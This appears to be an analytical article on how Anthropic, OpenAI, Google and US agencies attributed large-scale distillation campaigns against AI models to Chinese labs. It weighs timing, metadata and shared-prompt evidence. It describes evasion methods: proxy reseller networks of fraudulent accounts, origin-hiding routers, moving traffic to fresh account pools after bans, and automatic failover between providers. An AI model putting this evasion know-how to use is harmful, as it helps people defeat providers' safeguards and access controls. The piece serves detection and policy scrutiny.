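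An outsider can't tell how much the timing added to the evidence from shared payment methods. By "synchronized", Anthropic could mean that the accounts sent requests in the same second, or only that they became busier and quieter in the same hours. A dispatcher that gives each request to a random account produces the second pattern but not the first. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, with about 1 percent of the exchanges.

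Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude through several channels. Anthropic says this variety made it harder to recognize the campaign as one operation. Anthropic reports no timing evidence for this campaign and used metadata to link it to Moonshot.

MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that somebody was actively managing the campaign, but weaker evidence that the accounts had one controller, because Anthropic doesn't report how quickly other heavy users switched.

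It would also help to know how the switch was distributed across the accounts. If every account moved about half of its requests in the same hour, somebody probably changed one setting in a central program. But if half of the accounts moved all of their requests, at different times of day, unrelated programmers might have produced a similar pattern.

Anthropic also checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Such a match can easily happen by chance. If a lab releases a model every three months, and an analyst accepts any campaign that peaks in the month before a release, an unrelated campaign has a one in three chance of fitting, so the likelihood ratio is at most 3. The check could have counted against MiniMax's involvement if the dates had been far apart, but it adds little to the evidence from the metadata.

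### One reseller, many customers

According to Anthropic, the labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, a new one takes its place. Anthropic doesn't report how long the replacement takes, so outsiders can't compare the delay with such a network's usual rate of adding accounts.

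One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Timing evidence linking all 20,000 would identify only the reseller that ran them. Anthropic would need evidence about individual requests, such as their metadata or a repeated prompt, to find out which came from a lab. The total of 24,000 accounts is also hard to interpret, because it may include accounts that a reseller opened and that carried a lab's requests only part of the time.

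Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a smaller case. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The customer with the grant application had used it for about an hour, so a daily profile of the account would have revealed almost nothing about that person.

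Anthropic linked the reseller to an account farm it had already banned, based on the fact that the operators of both logged in through the same proxies. This is IP address evidence, and it points to the operators rather than to any customer.

In the same report, Anthropic says that Moonshot, which sells access to its own model, Kimi, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Kimi's users decided when to ask, Moonshot decided which requests to forward, and the proxy service presumably decided which account would carry them. The accounts' active hours would therefore mainly reflect the habits of Kimi's users. Anthropic says DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude.

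MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect its users' exchanges for training. If so, the reseller and the lab would be the same organization, but the prompts would come from unrelated users with no interest in distillation.

SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought some of its training data from vendors that had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. A lab that buys data this way needs no accounts of its own to collect it, so a timing test has no accounts to link to the lab.

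### Alibaba's second pool

The September report names seven Chinese labs. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, produced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The campaign used two main pools of accounts. Its operators disguised the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, with home internet addresses, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned this pool, they quickly moved their traffic to the second.

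This is the best public example of a reaction to a ban, although Anthropic doesn't define "quickly" or publish the traffic of either pool. A ban also counts as only one event, however many accounts it covers. The case for a single controller is much stronger if the same work continued on the new accounts. Alibaba's software inserted a fixed prompt into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic used this shared prompt to attribute all the activity to one coordinated effort. Anthropic therefore connected the accounts through the content of their requests, and the timing is consistent with that connection.

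Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that develops its own models. An analyst who assumed that each pool of accounts served one lab would have attributed all three companies' requests to Alibaba.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba have also changed. In a June letter to two US senators, it reported about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The larger number of exchanges in September is easy to explain, because it covers a longer period and Anthropic may have found more of the traffic. The difference in accounts is harder to reconcile, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. The second pool may have contained the other 20,000, or Anthropic may have changed its rule for which accounts to count.

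### How busy the accounts were

The last column of the table uses figures from the September report to estimate how well timing alone could have linked these accounts. As in the earlier example, the estimates assume that a dispatcher assigns requests at random and that demand varies by 30 percent from hour to hour, and they use a standard of one in 100 billion.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day | Log needed to link two accounts |
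|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million in one day | 860 | 2 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | 280 | 6 days |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days | 13 | 2 years |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | 300,000 in ten days | 6 | 12 years |

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, rotated through a small number of accounts, so each was busy enough for a timing test to work within a week. Moonshot's forwarded requests were spread so thinly that no provider could wait for the evidence to build up. An analyst who already suspected a small group of accounts could accept a weaker match, but even then testing individual pairs would probably take years.

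These estimates are rough because Anthropic gives only rounded totals for most campaigns, the Zhipu row is based on the assumption that its two figures cover the same ten days, and real dispatchers may not choose accounts at random. The accounts may also have carried other customers' requests, which would make them busier and easier to link to one another, but no easier to link to a lab.

Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, which it then extended, and most of its requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Xiaomi was replaying its own users' conversations to Claude, so it makes sense that the requests followed a period of heavy free use. As with MiniMax's product plans, the timing supports this explanation, but the explanation rests mainly on other evidence.

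### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its accusations on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. It released the memo publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank. In Reuters' quotations from the memo, carried by the Pakistani newspaper The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) also quotes a reference to "new, obfuscated methods" of evading OpenAI's defenses.

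These passages describe who was behind the accounts and how they hid, but not when the accounts were active. A router of this kind can hide an IP address, but it doesn't by itself change when requests arrive. Timing might therefore still help link accounts that use one, unless the router also adds delays or combines many customers' traffic.

Google reported the same day that it had found more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. TechInformed describes them as one cluster and notes that in this kind of attack the attacker has legitimate access to the model. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes them as one session. If a single account sent them all, there were no other accounts to link, and an ordinary usage limit might have been enough to detect the activity. Google attributed the copying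 attempts to "commercially motivated" actors. It adjusted Gemini's defenses but, according to Ars Technica, did not explain how.

### What US agencies recommend

A White House memo in April accused foreign groups, principally in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted by Lawfare. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a more detailed account in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai.

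The agencies advise AI companies to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. A new account that starts at maximum usage may have taken over a banned account's work, or it may belong to a company that has just moved a finished product from another provider.

U.S. agencies also recommend correlating timing and behavior across account pools, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). StepFun, for example, reportedly used pools of employee accounts and balanced its sessions among them. The agencies repeat the claim about MiniMax's 24-hour switch and treat it as evidence that the company monitored providers and had its infrastructure ready. They may have taken the claim from Anthropic,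 so their account shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Comparing activity across providers could reveal links that none of them can see alone. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that automatically moves requests to another channel when a provider blocks them. If Anthropic refuses a request and the same text reaches OpenAI two seconds later, Anthropic sees only the refusal and OpenAI sees only the second request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already cooperate against distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But SecureWorld points out that competing labs have no established way to share information on the scale the agencies want, and that the agencies don't specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

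A link to a particular company can also mean different things to different providers. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they serve Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which US export rules allow. An account linked to Alibaba's Singapore office would break Anthropic's access rules but might belong to an ordinary OpenAI customer.

The most contentious recommendation is to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. Secrecy stops an operator from noticing the change and moving to other accounts. But a customer wrongly linked to a campaign can't appeal a measure they don't know about. SecureWorld warns that behavioral rules can mistake a large business or a team testing a model for a distiller, and can miss real distillers.

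### What the companies have not published

Anthropic said in February that it had built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. In September, it said it uses metadata and "signals of irregular activity" to find accounts in proxy networks. It then tries to attribute the accounts to an organization before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. Accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country may have to pass an identity check.

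Neither the February post nor the section on distillation in the September report gives a matching window, a threshold, an error rate or any raw data. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it compared, how often its tools link unrelated customers, or how many bans were overturned on appeal. Without this information, nobody outside the company can calculate a likelihood ratio for "coordinated timing" or test whether a published method would have found the same accounts. Anthropic also doesn't mention working hours as evidence in these cases.

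Anthropic has a good reason to keep some of this secret, because an operator who knew the matching window could add delays slightly longer than it. But a false-positive rate measured on customers known to be unrelated would help outsiders judge the evidence and would be of little use to an evader.

Klein told Fox News that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its findings. That confidence may well be justified, but it is based on all the evidence, including metadata that apparently led to named employees, so it does not show how reliable the timing evidence is by itself.

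### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little in the press coverage of these reports, though not replying before a news deadline is neither an admission nor a denial. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its article. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

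Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's AI industry research institute. He attributes the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance and says distillation is common throughout the industry. He spoke before Anthropic's September report named SenseTime. He is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees, but whether Alibaba controlled or used the accounts is a separate question. China's foreign ministry called the White House's description "slander", according to 4o4-ai, a news site relaying Ars Technica.

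Some outside criticism concerns the accusers' interests. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic is a prominent supporter of limits on chip sales to China and used the February accusations to argue for them. Ars Technica describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. Both observations are reasons for someone outside the companies to check the evidence, though neither shows that it is wrong.

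The US advisory only partly provides that check. SecureWorld points out that it presents the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns as an inference, without direct evidence. Some of its dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

A court could examine the logs more closely, although the legal basis for a case is uncertain. VentureBeat cites the law firm Winston & Strawn, which doubts that AI companies hold copyright in their models' outputs. A claim for breach of contract looks more promising, but is hard to enforce against foreign companies that act through proxies and false accounts. The accuser would probably also have to prove who used the accounts.
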